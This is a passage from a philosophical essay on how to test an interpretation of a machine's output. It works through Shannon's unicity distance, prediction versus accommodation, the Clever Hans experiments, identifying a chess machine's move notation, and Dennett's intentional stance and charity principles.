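where $H(K)$ is the logarithm of the number of keys, if all are equally likely, and $D$ is the redundancy of the language per letter. Redundancy measures how far a language restricts what can come next. In English, "u" follows "q" so regularly that a writer could leave it out without losing anything.

Shannon's derivation uses an idealised "random cipher", in which decoding with a wrong key amounts to drawing a random string of letters. The expected number of wrong keys that give a sensible message is then the number of wrong keys times the fraction of strings that are sensible. This fraction shrinks by a constant factor with each letter, so the formula is again $N \times p^n$, with letters as the cases. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, so each new letter rules out about four fifths of the remaining wrong keys.

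A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout a message, has 26! keys. The base-ten logarithm of this number is 26.6 (Shannon's summary gives "about 20", which is too low), and dividing it by 0.7 gives 38 letters. The real figure is lower because a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet, and keys that differ only in unused letters all decode it to the same text. Shannon corrected for this and for the slow build-up of redundancy at the start of a message, and arrived at about 27 letters. He reported that this agreed with experience, in which there is nearly always a unique solution at 30 letters and it is usually easy to find several at 20.

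He also applied the result to disputed decipherments, such as the secret messages that enthusiasts claim to have found in Shakespeare's plays, which they take as proof that Francis Bacon wrote the plays. A solution is trustworthy if its key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance. With no more text than that, even an ingenious solution is "highly suspicious", because the analyst may have read it into the text.

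A code-breaker often doesn't know what type of cipher she is dealing with. Shannon treated the type as part of the key, which makes $N$ larger. An interpreter should likewise count in $N$ every kind of scheme she would have accepted. For example, if she was also prepared to read all the arithmetic rows from right to left, she had twice as many schemes to choose from. She then needs one more bit of evidence, which a small part of one row provides.

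Making the choice again for every row weakens the evidence much more. Suppose she reads each row in whichever direction suits her, and this doubles $p$. After five rows she should expect between two and three wrong schemes instead of 0.08, although a sixth row would remove them. But no number of rows is enough if she may decide, row by row, whether the machine is asserting an equation or denying it. Haugeland's first table then fits perfectly, because the machine denies that 9 ÷ 9 is 8, denies that 1 is 83 + 7, and so on. This single yes-or-no choice per row guarantees a fit whenever the row looks like an equation. For such rows $p = 1$, so $N \times 1^n$ is just $N$. A million rows would eliminate no more tables than one row would, and the scheme would accept any digit after "7 4 0 1".

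$p$ can also be 1 when the scheme is strict, if the standard of sense is too loose. In one of Shannon's examples of an "ideal" secrecy system, someone applies a substitution cipher to an artificial language in which all letters are equally common and each is independent of the last. Every string is then an equally good message, and no amount of text will reveal the key.

### Old cases and new cases

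Haugeland presents the second table after the six rows, as though he had found it by studying them. Philosophers of science would call this *accommodation*, as opposed to *prediction*, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction gives a theory more support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that only the ignorant should be impressed by such successes. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that theories proposed in advance usually have some other support, and that people credit the timing instead.

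The formula $N \times p^n$ has no term for when the facts became known, and to that extent it supports Mill and Keynes. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. A table built to fit the six rows was bound to fit them, but there was no guarantee that such a table existed. If the machine had printed random rows with the same pattern of repeated marks, the chance of finding even one table that made all six true would have been at most about 1 in 5,000, assuming the other rows are no easier to fit than the first. They are longer and, if anything, harder. The six rows are therefore good evidence that the machine prints arithmetic.

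Deborah Mayo replies to Giere in a similar way, using a simpler case. If a teacher adds up her pupils' test scores and divides by the number of pupils, she has built her claim about the average entirely from the scores, yet the claim could hardly fit them if it were false.

But choosing the table does use up part of the old evidence. On the rough count, six rows supply about 53 bits and the choice uses 40, which leaves about a dozen as evidence that there was any pattern to find. (Dennett counts a pattern as real if it gives a shorter description of the data, a test that relies on a similar saving.) John Worrall makes the corresponding point about physics. Given the wave theory, physicists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the light and dark bands it produces. Those bands support the claim about the wavelength only if the wave theory has independent support, and on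 their own they do little to support the theory itself.

New rows are stronger evidence than old ones because the interpreter didn't use them to choose her table. Once she has fixed one table, a randomly wrong table has a chance of $p^3$, or about 1 in 80 million, of fitting three new rows, no matter how many tables she looked through first. The strength of the evidence from old rows depends heavily on that number, and often nobody knows it. She may have tried reading the rows backwards, dropped a row that looked like a misprint, or given up on three other kinds of code, and not remembered any of it. Mayo's example of this problem is a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If a researcher checks a hundred unrelated pairs, each with a one in twenty chance of looking connected, she should expect about five to look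 connected.

On this account, a case is new if it played no part in choosing the scheme. A row that the machine printed last year counts as new if the interpreter did not look at it while drawing up her table.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows how large the difference can be. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher argues that she probably has a reliable method, since luck would rarely produce 99 correct guesses. Counting the possible lists also gives no reason to trust the first person. Of the $2^{100}$ possible lists, only two fit the first 99 tosses, and they disagree about the hundredth.

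In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and the difference between the two people almost disappears. Very few lists follow such a simple rule, which suggests that the order of events matters less than how many lists each person was in effect choosing from.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a further reason to be careful with old cases. Most data contain errors, and a theory flexible enough to match every detail will match the errors too, which is called *overfitting*. Suppose the arithmetic machine misprints a row, so that the right table translates it as the false equation "8 − 4 = 3 + 2". An interpreter who adds an exception to make the row true improves her fit to the old rows, but the exception will make her misread correct rows later. Hitchcock and Sober suggest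 that accommodation is a bad method only when it has no guard against overfitting. One guard is Akaike's criterion from statistics, under which a model scores higher for making the data probable and lower for each adjustable quantity. On their view, success with new cases is valuable as a sign that the theorist did not overfit. An interpreter who can show this another way, for instance because her table had no room for exceptions, loses little by having seen the rows first.

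The same problem arises for computer models of human thinking. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn that a model may match people's behaviour closely only because it is flexible, whether or not it reflects how people think. They recommend that psychologists choose between models by how well each generalises to other data.

### Clever Hans

New cases can still mislead an interpreter if they are all of the same kind. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans answered questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him with counting frames and number cards, and Hans appeared to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. Anyone could ask him something new, and he usually got it right. The scheme also looked strict, because three taps meant three whatever the question.

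In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. In some of the latter, he held up number cards that only the horse could see. In others, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear for it to add, so that neither man knew the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
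|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a bad day cannot explain the difference. Hans tapped fourteen when von Osten showed him an eight without knowing what it was, then tapped eight when von Osten showed it again and knew the number. In a spelling test, Hans had to tap out the position of each letter on a chart. He got only "a" and "s" right, the two letters whose places Pfungst knew. On another occasion, Hans named the right weekday for four dates out of fourteen, and his keeper, who was standing by, knew those four.

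Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out where the help was coming from. Hans was right in 89 per cent of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort did not cause the difference. Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was watching people's small movements. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped.

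The same taps could thus be interpreted under two schemes, as answers to questions about numbers or as responses to a person's posture. In an ordinary demonstration the questioner knew the answer, so both schemes predicted the same number of taps. If the only alternative had been random tapping, 41 correct cards out of 42 would have been enough to establish the number scheme. But they were almost no evidence for it over the posture scheme, which also predicted nearly all of them.

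The single $p$ in the formula hides this. Each rival $r$ has its own probability $p_{r,i}$ of fitting each case $i$, and the expected number that remain is the sum

$$\sum_{r} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{r,i}.$$

If the cases are independent and equally selective, this reduces to $N \times p^n$. But a rival that agrees with the favoured scheme about every case adds 1 to the sum, however large $n$ is. The interpreter can rule it out only by finding a case on which the two schemes disagree, which is impossible if they agree about every case anyone could arrange. Pfungst could find such cases because a questioner can be out of sight or not know the answer. Distinguishing the two arithmetic tables requires a row in which swapping "0" and "+" makes a difference.

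It also matters how an investigator sorts such cases. Before Pfungst had proper blinders he used smaller ones, and in 39 of 108 trials he couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials, but in only 24 per cent of the 25 trials in which he definitely could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right more than half the time without seeing the questioner, and the posture scheme would have looked false.

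Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear questions people asked only in their heads. To test it, he blocked the supposed sound in 20 trials, for example with lined ear-muffs or by closing his own nose and mouth, and Hans was wrong in 19 of them. In 28 trials he let the sound through, and Hans was always right. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst had not asked the question even silently. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten knew which result his theory required in each trial, and ear-muffs would not have stopped Hans from seeing a movement of his head.

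## Reading a machine's marks as chess moves

An interpreter has much more to check when reading a chess machine's marks than when reading a horse's taps. Any number of taps could be the answer to some sum, but a wrong table for translating marks into chess moves will make most of the moves illegal. Anyone who knows the rules can see that they are illegal without first guessing what the machine is trying to do.

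### Why chess became the standard case

Chess suits this purpose partly because every position is exact. Haugeland explains the advantage by comparing two ways of betting at poker, with coloured chips or with tablespoons of coloured sand, where blue is worth a hundred, red ten and white one. If the players can measure sand only to within 2 per cent, there is no point in betting 613, because the error on the six blue spoonfuls is worth about four times as much as the three white ones. With chips, the bet is exact. A chess piece is like a chip in this respect. A knight placed slightly off-centre is still on f3, and such errors don't build up. After forty moves, two observers with the same table will still agree about where every piece stands.

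They will also agree about which moves are possible next. A beginner can list the 30 or 35 legal moves without much trouble, and the rules define checkmate just as precisely. Haugeland contrasts this with writing good poetry or holding a normal conversation, where even describing what would count as success takes a major effort.

In chess, as in peg solitaire, it doesn't matter what the pieces are made of. An interpreter can therefore ignore what the machine's marks look like and ask only how the machine uses them.

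### Moves, legal moves and good moves

Someone who says that a machine is playing chess may mean only that its marks denote moves, because some fixed table translates each mark into the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands. A stronger claim is that the moves are also legal in the positions that arise. A still stronger claim is that they are also good moves, which tend to win games or at least avoid losing them. Each stronger claim adds a condition that might not hold.

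| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The marks denote moves | The same mark needs different meanings on different occasions, or a robot arm connected to the machine moves a different piece from the one the table names |
| The moves are legal | By the table, the machine moves a piece from an empty square, slides a rook through a pawn, or leaves its own king in check |
| The moves are good | The machine gives pieces away for nothing about as often as it would if it picked legal moves at random |

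The claim that the marks denote moves is hard to test by itself. Suppose a machine prints the labels of two randomly chosen squares each time. Its designer may have meant each pair as a move, but nobody could discover this from the printout, because every way of matching labels to squares would fit it equally well.

A robot arm that moved the pieces would help show whether a scheme interprets the machine's marks correctly. Haugeland calls such a device an output transducer, a part that turns tokens into physical actions. If a scheme interprets a token as a decision to do something, the machine should normally go on to do it. An arm that carries a piece from e2 to e4 whenever the scheme translates the marks as "e2 to e4" supports the scheme, even if the move is absurd. Without an arm or a manual, the evidence that the marks denote moves at all has to come from the legality of the moves the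 scheme assigns to them.

### Counting the tables that legality rules out

Suppose each mark consists of two labels, one for the square a piece leaves and one for the square where it lands. Castling is written as a move of the king. The interpreter knows this but not which label belongs to which square. She can match the 64 labels to the 64 squares in 64! ways, or about $1.3 \times 10^{89}$.

A wrong table turns each mark into some pair of different squares. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 such pairs, of which about 35 are legal moves in an average position. If a wrong table in effect picks a pair at random, it has about one chance in 115 of producing a legal move. The survival formula used for the arithmetic machine then gives these numbers:

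| Plies checked | Wrong tables expected to remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ |
| 10 | $3.1 \times 10^{68}$ |
| 20 | $7.5 \times 10^{47}$ |
| 30 | $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 40 | 4.4 million |
| 43 | 2.9 |
| 44 | 0.025 |

The expected number drops below one at the forty-fourth ply, after 22 moves by each side. That is little more than half of the forty-move game Haugeland takes as typical.

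This count assumes that the machine plays both sides. If a person plays White and uses the table to choose what to type, she ensures that White's moves are legal under it, so their legality is not evidence for the table. Only the machine's replies are evidence, and 44 replies take slightly more than one typical game.

### Tables that survive longer than they should

The formula treats each ply as a fresh gamble for a wrong table, but some wrong tables resemble the right one closely enough to pass many plies in a row. One of them reverses the board from left to right, so that the a-file becomes the h-file, the b-file becomes the g-file, and so on. The two armies start in nearly symmetrical formation, and only the king and queen are out of place in the reflection. Here is how the right table and its mirror image read the start of the Ruy Lopez, one of the most common openings:

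| Ply | By the right table | By the mirror-image table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pawn e2 to e4 | Pawn d2 to d4 |
| 2 | Pawn e7 to e5 | Pawn d7 to d5 |
| 3 | Knight g1 to f3 | Knight b1 to c3 |
| 4 | Knight b8 to c6 | Knight g8 to f6 |
| 5 | Bishop f1 to b5 | Bishop c1 to g5 |
| 6 | Pawn a7 to a6 | Pawn h7 to h6 |
| 7 | Bishop b5 to a4 | Bishop g5 to h4 |
| 8 | Knight g8 to f6 | Knight b8 to c6 |
| 9 | King e1 to g1 (castling) | Queen d1 to b1 |
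| 10 | Bishop f8 to e7 | Bishop c8 to d7 |
| 11 | Rook f1 to e1 | c1 to d1, but c1 is empty |

The mirror-image table gives a legal game for ten plies. A randomly wrong table would have about one chance in $4 \times 10^{20}$ of lasting that long. The mirror image fails at the eleventh ply because it turns an earlier castling move into a queen move, which leaves the rook where it was. If neither side had moved its king or queen, the mirror-image game would probably have stayed legal for longer.

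Other wrong tables still fit the record because their errors involve only squares that have not come up. Paul Morphy's win at the Paris opera in 1858 lasted 33 plies. If we write each move as a pair of squares, the record includes only 32 of the 64. An interpreter could shuffle the labels of the other 32 in 32! ways, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, without changing her reading of any move. The formula's prediction of about $10^{21}$ wrong tables after 33 plies is therefore too low by a factor of at least a hundred trillion.

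A second game that used other parts of the board would rule out most of these tables. For example, under a table that swaps the labels for a3 and h3, a pawn's step from a2 to a3 becomes a leap across the whole board. But if the machine always plays the same opening and its games end early, these two labels may not appear for a long time. An opponent can test them sooner by steering the game towards the unused squares.

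### What good moves add

An interpreter who checks only whether moves are legal cannot tell a chess player from a machine that picks legal moves at random, because the random machine will never make an illegal move, however long she watches. She needs to look at which legal moves the machine chooses.

Suppose White's pawn attacks the machine's queen, and 7 of the machine's 35 legal moves would save the queen. A machine that chooses at random will save it one time in five. If the same sort of threat arises ten times, the random machine has about one chance in ten million of saving the queen every time, and about one in 240,000 of saving it at least nine times. So if a machine answers nearly all of ten such threats, it is very hard to believe that it is choosing at random.

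A machine could also pass this test by moving its queen every turn, whether or not the queen was under attack. The interpreter can check for this by setting up two positions that are identical except that White's pawn attacks the queen in the first and stands one square further back in the second. If the machine moves its queen only in the first position, the threat seems to be why it moved the queen. This is like Pfungst's comparison of a questioner who knew the answer with one who did not.

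Move quality also helps eliminate wrong tables. Haugeland observes that most of the 30 or 35 options in a typical position are pointless or plainly stupid, and supposes for the sake of argument that only three are worth considering. If the interpreter requires each move to be one of these three, a random wrong table has about a 1 in 1,344 chance of passing each ply, instead of 1 in 115. The expected number of wrong tables remaining then drops below one after 29 plies. The mirror-image table would also have looked doubtful sooner. At the ninth ply, the right table has White castling to protect the king, while the reflection has White's queen retreating to b1 for no obvious reason.

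The disadvantage is that deciding whether a move is worth considering, unlike deciding whether it is legal, takes judgment. Haugeland notes that some endings, such as king and rook against king, have procedures guaranteed to force checkmate, but that most other positions have no feasible procedure for finding the best move. Modern chess programs, which are much stronger than any human player, can grade each move consistently. An interpreter who uses one should still choose the program and the passing grade before the game. Otherwise she can call a quiet retreat good when that supports her table and weak when a good move would support a rival table.

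### Illegal moves and terrible ones

Haugeland points out that whether something counts as a mistake depends on the result one has specified. A machine can therefore follow its heuristics perfectly and still make a terrible move, which is a mistake if the specified result is winning. An illegal move is a mistake relative to the rules.

A single terrible move therefore does little to show that the table is wrong. Blunders may even support the table, if they have a pattern that makes sense only in chess. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) mentions a player who falls for knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, and suggests that such a player has a bias in how they discard lines of play while searching. A knight fork exists only if the table puts the knight and the two pieces on the right squares. If an interpreter can predict that the machine will fall for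 the next fork, its losses are good evidence for her table. A machine that gave away a piece at every opportunity would similarly support the table, because its moves would be terrible but not random.

Terrible moves count against the claim that the machine plays well, and it would not take many to undermine it. If the machine saves its queen from only five of the ten threats, a machine choosing moves at random would do at least as well about once in 30 attempts.

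The claim that the table is right can absorb far more illegal moves, because a random wrong table so rarely produces a legal one. Suppose the interpreter decides beforehand how many illegal moves she will tolerate. The expected number of wrong tables within that limit drops below one after this many plies:

| Illegal moves allowed | Plies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 59 |
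| Half of all moves | About 120 |

Each illegal move she allows reduces her evidence by one ply, plus a little more because the move could have come at any point in the game. These figures exclude tables that nearly match the right one, which need separate tests however many illegal moves she allows.

She also has to decide how the game continues after an illegal move. In ordinary play, the player takes back the illegal move and makes another. If the machine picked squares at random, it would need about 115 attempts on average to find a legal move. A legal second attempt is therefore some evidence that the illegal move was the machine's mistake and that the table is sound.

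The pattern of illegal moves can also help identify their cause. If they all involve the labels for a3 and h3, the interpreter has probably swapped those two labels. If they all involve a pawn moving diagonally to an empty square, just after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares to stand beside it, she probably doesn't know the en passant rule. The move is legal, so she should correct her list of rules, not the table. Illegal moves scattered over many squares and pieces, with normal play in between, look more like faults in the machine. She needs to test any correction to the table or the rules on new games, because she chose it to remove the failures in the old ones.

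### The standards that make something a chess move

About 120 plies would identify the table of a machine that made illegal moves half the time. Many chess players would still deny that the machine was playing chess, so a statistical relation to chess is apparently not enough to count as playing it.

The same difficulty arises for the idea in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Recording any pair of squares takes about 12 bits, but someone who knows the table and the rules only has to record which of about 35 legal moves the machine made, which takes about 5 bits and so saves nearly 7 per ply. The table takes 296 bits to write down, so the total saving exceeds its length by the forty-fourth ply, exactly where the expected number of wrong tables drops below one. (The rules of chess take up space too, but they are the same for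 every machine.) A machine that makes legal moves half the time allows a smaller saving, which exceeds the length of its table after about 120 plies, so by this measure its chess is a real pattern as well.

Haugeland's essay *Pattern and Being*, a reading and critique of Dennett's account, examines what it takes to recognise a pattern. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes a passage from Haugeland's collection *Having Thought* that distinguishes recognition from mere response. If a lamp lights up whenever a machine prints a certain mark, an observer could say that the lamp responds to the mark, to the ink or to the movement of the paper, and nothing about the lamp makes one of these descriptions right. A person who recognises the mark as a bishop's move can be mistaken, unlike the lamp, because bishops move only in certain ways.

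Haugeland thinks these standards come from the larger pattern. A carved piece or a printed label is a bishop only because of its place in a game where bishops move diagonally. But recognition must also depend on the object in front of the observer, or she could impose the larger pattern on anything. In *Reading for Feburary*, an online discussion that Streetlight (2016) opened about the essay, a participant called Pneumenon describes someone who plans a whole chess game in his head, then declares that each ring of his phone is the next move. The phone cannot play an illegal move, because the game would continue in the same way whatever the phone did, and any other repeated event would serve just as well.

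*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* examines a later essay by Haugeland, *Truth and Rule-Following*, which describes two skills that an observer needs. "Mundane" skills enable her to recognise the pieces and see where they go, while "constitutive" skills enable her to tell whether what she has seen accords with the rules. Suppose she identifies a piece as a bishop and then sees it move straight up a file. These findings conflict only given the rule that bishops move diagonally. According to Pierre-Normand, another participant in the discussion that Streetlight opened, she may have mistaken a rook for a bishop, misjudged how the piece moved, or got the rule wrong, and no further rule determines which to correct. Astronomers faced a similar choice when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and inferred an unknown planet, which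 turned out to be Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but in that case the laws eventually had to change.

Haugeland also requires an "excluded zone" of things that an observer could recognise if they happened, but that the standards forbid. In chess, an average position rules out about 3,997 of the 4,032 pairs of squares. Legality is therefore a demanding test in chess, whereas the phone's game provides no test because it rules out nothing.

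An observer who adopts the standards must also insist on them. When something appears to break them, she has to find out what went wrong and fix it or, if she can't, end up "giving up the game". Haugeland accepts that, strictly speaking, there are no illegal chess moves. On this view, someone who slides a rook through a pawn has not made a chess move. This is a reason to deny that the half-legal machine plays chess, but it doesn't determine how many failures an observer should try to explain before she gives up.

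*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland treats the standards as correct by definition. He says that anyone who modifies them changes the game, but someone trying to understand an unfamiliar practice may have been wrong about which game it was. The paper concedes that his view may suit chess, since people made up its rules. The objection still applies to the chess machine, because the rules of chess do not determine which game the machine plays. An observer who learns about en passant from its printout has learned more about the game it was already playing.

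Whether "it is playing chess" is an observation or an inference depends partly on the observer's experience. Someone who has just drawn up a table has to infer it from the legality of one move after another. After months of reading printouts, she may see that the machine has attacked her queen, as a chess player sees it on a board. In a note on Haugeland's essay, Dennett suggests that our ability to recognise things could rest on algorithms that are not algorithms for recognising. The experienced reader may therefore depend on much processing that she could not describe. But if another observer disagrees, her confidence doesn't settle the matter, and they have to check the moves against the table.

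A stricter observer might say that playing chess requires more than making legal moves, since human players also hold one another to the rules. Dennett concedes that chess computers play in a severely reduced version of the human setting. They cannot cheat, tip over the table, lose on purpose to cheer up a friend, or abandon the game to go waterskiing. He doubts that this matters much for his purposes. But it is easy to test whether a machine holds its opponent to the rules. If the operator types an illegal move, one machine may reject it and wait for a different move, while a second may carry on from the impossible position, even if both have made only legal moves themselves.

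## Attributing beliefs and goals to a chess player

Most people who play against a chess machine never read its program. They choose their moves by considering what the machine is trying to do and what it has noticed. An observer with a sound table for interpreting the machine's marks can do the same. She then has a second scheme, built on that table, which interprets the machine's play in terms of beliefs and goals. She can test this scheme by using it to predict the machine's moves.

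### Three ways to predict a recapture

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a chess computer. In one line of the Ruy Lopez, Black's queen captures White's queen on d4 at the sixth move. A computer playing White then has thirty legal moves, and only one of them, knight from f3 to d4, captures Black's queen in return. Chess players call such a move forced, although the rules allow the other twenty-nine.

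An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts the machine's move from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. She traces the electrical effects of the typed move through the hardware until the printer strikes the paper. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", but it would work in principle.

From the *design stance*, she reads the program and assumes the machine will run it correctly. If the program tries each legal move, counts the material left after Black's best reply and picks the move with the highest total, she can do the same calculation. Every move except the recapture leaves White a queen down, so she predicts knight to d4.

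From the *intentional stance*, she asks what a rational player with the machine's goals and information would do. She assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the position, in which it has just lost its queen. She again predicts knight to d4, without needing to know anything about the program.

The three predictions agree here because nothing has gone wrong. If a programming error makes the machine skip all captures by knights, an observer who has read the program will predict some other move, while one who relies on the machine's rationality will still expect the recapture. If a circuit burns out, only the physical stance can yield the right prediction. Each step away from the physics saves work by adding an assumption. The design stance assumes the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes the design is good.

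Dennett thought the saving was worth the risk. Even in 1971, he wrote, the best chess computers had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move. That move depends on what information the interpreter attributes to the machine. For instance, she may need to decide whether it knows that she can't see four moves ahead, or that she has a weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. He regarded the choice of stance as practical: the same person can use the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. For prediction, it makes no difference whether she calls what she attributes "beliefs" or something more cautious. (Whether successful prediction would make the beliefs real is a separate question.)

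One correct prediction is modest evidence, since a machine that picked legal moves at random would recapture one time in thirty. But the interpreter has to predict a move at every turn, so she needs a general standard for which beliefs and goals to attribute.

### What makes sense when truth does not apply

Truth was the standard for the arithmetic machine, but a chess move is neither true nor false. Haugeland's broader standard of making sense takes its place, and all four of its conditions can apply to a chess player:

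- *Rationality.* If the scheme says that the machine has noticed an attack on its queen and wants to keep her, the machine should usually do something about the attack. It should also drop beliefs that conflict, such as that its bishop guards a square and that its bishop is off the board.
- *Reliable links to the world.* If the operator types "pawn to e4", the machine should come to believe that there is a pawn on e4. This half of the condition comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Haugeland adds the other half, that the machine should carry out what it decides.
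- *Conversational relevance.* Asked which side is winning, the machine should name a side, even if it names the wrong one. Haugeland takes this condition from Paul Grice's work on conversation.
- *The preconditions of speech acts.* This condition comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A player can claim a draw by repetition only if the same position has occurred three times. A machine that made the claim on its second move would be using the words wrongly, or the interpreter would have misread them.

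A machine that only prints moves produces too little output for the last two conditions to apply, so its interpreter has to rely on rationality and the links to the board. Each added ability, such as offering draws or commenting on the game, gives her another way to find out if her scheme is wrong.

Haugeland knows of no property of rules that would guarantee good sense the way truth-preserving rules guarantee truth. He suggests, not very seriously, "nonasininity-preservation".

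### The principle of charity

Philosophers often call conditions like these principles of charity, a name Haugeland considers a misnomer. It suggests that the interpreter is being generous, but Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of charity, thought that interpreters had no choice but to apply it.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can find out only which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. What a person accepts depends both on what the words mean and on what the person believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them, and then to work out the meanings. If a reading made the speaker wrong about nearly everything, that would be a reason to doubt the reading. Suppose an interpreter translates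 a foreign player's word as "queen" and concludes that the player believes the queen starts in a corner, moves only along ranks and files, and comes two to a side. It would be more sensible to translate the word as "rook".

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer, two of which apply even to a player who never speaks. His principle of charity says that Karl should believe and want what he ought to, given the evidence and training he has had. The "rationalization principle" says that these beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. The remaining constraints concern Karl's language. For example, his sentences should get their meanings by reasonably simple rules, and what he says should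 normally reveal what he believes.

Lewis's version of charity lets an interpreter attribute mistaken beliefs when the person's history explains them. If Karl learned chess from a book that left out the en passant rule, the interpreter should say that he believes the capture is illegal, because anyone who learned from that book would. Davidson also allowed for mistakes that are easy to explain, but he started by assuming that the person agrees with the interpreter.

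Dennett's principle, which resembles Lewis's, is that a system's beliefs are the ones it ought to have given what it can perceive, and its desires are the ones it ought to have given its needs. He justified this for animals by appealing to natural selection, which he thought would produce creatures that mostly respond appropriately to their surroundings. For a chess computer, the justification has to come from its designers' competence.

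### Does the assumption of rationality make the reading untestable?

All these principles tell the interpreter to look for a reading on which the player is reasonable, so perhaps she is bound to find one. The objection, set out in steps, goes as follows:

1. The interpreter cannot observe beliefs or goals, so conduct is her only evidence, including anything the player says.
2. An act is evidence for a belief only if she assumes a goal, and evidence for a goal only if she assumes a belief.
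3. She assumes that the player is rational and does what its beliefs and goals make reasonable.
4. For any act, some combination of belief and goal would make it reasonable.
5. Whenever an act does not fit the combination she has chosen, she may choose another.
6. Therefore no act can count against her reading.

Dennett illustrates the second step with a man standing under a tree. His standing there suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. If somebody asks him and he says yes, his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett replies that the circle breaks "in the long run and in general", because people mostly have the beliefs and desires their circumstances call for.

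This reply is too quick as it stands, since someone who doubts the assumption of rationality will not accept it as the way out. But the fifth step is open to doubt on other grounds. Suppose the machine gives up its queen for a pawn, and the interpreter has the same four explanations that she would have for a human player. Her opponent takes the queen and, in doing so, leaves a rook undefended. Each explanation now has consequences:

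| Explanation of the queen's loss | What the machine should do about the rook |
|---|---|
| It saw a forced mate | Ignore it, unless taking it is part of the mate |
| It overlooked the recapture | Take it |
| It wants to lose | Leave it and offer another piece |
| It believed its bishop was guarding the queen's square | Take it, then go on relying on the bishop in the wrong place |

If the machine takes the rook and there is no mate, that is evidence against two of the explanations. A later position can distinguish between the other two by showing whether the machine puts another piece on a square that it wrongly believes the bishop guards.

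A defender of the objection can say that players change their minds, and that the machine first wanted to lose and then wanted to win. Beliefs do have to change during a game, because the board changes. But if the interpreter fixes in advance *how* beliefs change, she cannot choose new ones to suit the next move. For instance, she might say that the machine always knows where every piece stands and always wants to win. Its beliefs in the next position then follow from the position, whatever move it makes.

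We can estimate how much freedom this removes. Suppose a fixed attribution narrows each choice to three of thirty legal moves. A machine that moves at random has one chance in ten billion of fitting the attribution ten times in a row. If the interpreter may explain away any two failures out of ten, the chance rises to about one in 2.7 million, which is still very small. If she may explain away every failure, any machine will fit, and the objection applies to her.

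The assumption of rationality can also fail. When a prediction goes wrong, Dennett says, people first revise what they thought the player knew, then how much it cared about its various goals, and only later question its rationality. If nothing works, they eventually abandon the stance, as they soon would with a machine that took back its queen only once in every thirty opportunities.

Dennett also uses changed circumstances in his reply to the behaviourists. Suppose a mouse learns to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. An experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of motions, it would jab its nose into empty air. If it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it, it will take a fifth step. Dennett thinks it obvious that it will. A behaviourist could answer that the mouse has learned to press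 the bar, however many steps that takes. Dennett's next example is a man trained to push the button under the longer of two pictures. If the training had taught him to respond to actual length, he would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Anyone who predicts his choice from his beliefs about the lengths will expect the illusion to fool him.

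Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, considers a related complaint, that observers can attribute different knowledge to the same system and have no standard for choosing between these attributions. He argues that states of knowledge may be as "robust" as any in science, and treats robustness as the test of what is real. He also expects the method to work best for structured, rigid tasks and poorly for open-ended deliberation, where too many things might turn out to be relevant. But even in chess, which is about as structured as tasks get, some combinations of belief and goal may imply the same move in every position, so observing more positions would not distinguish them.

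### Players who are not rational

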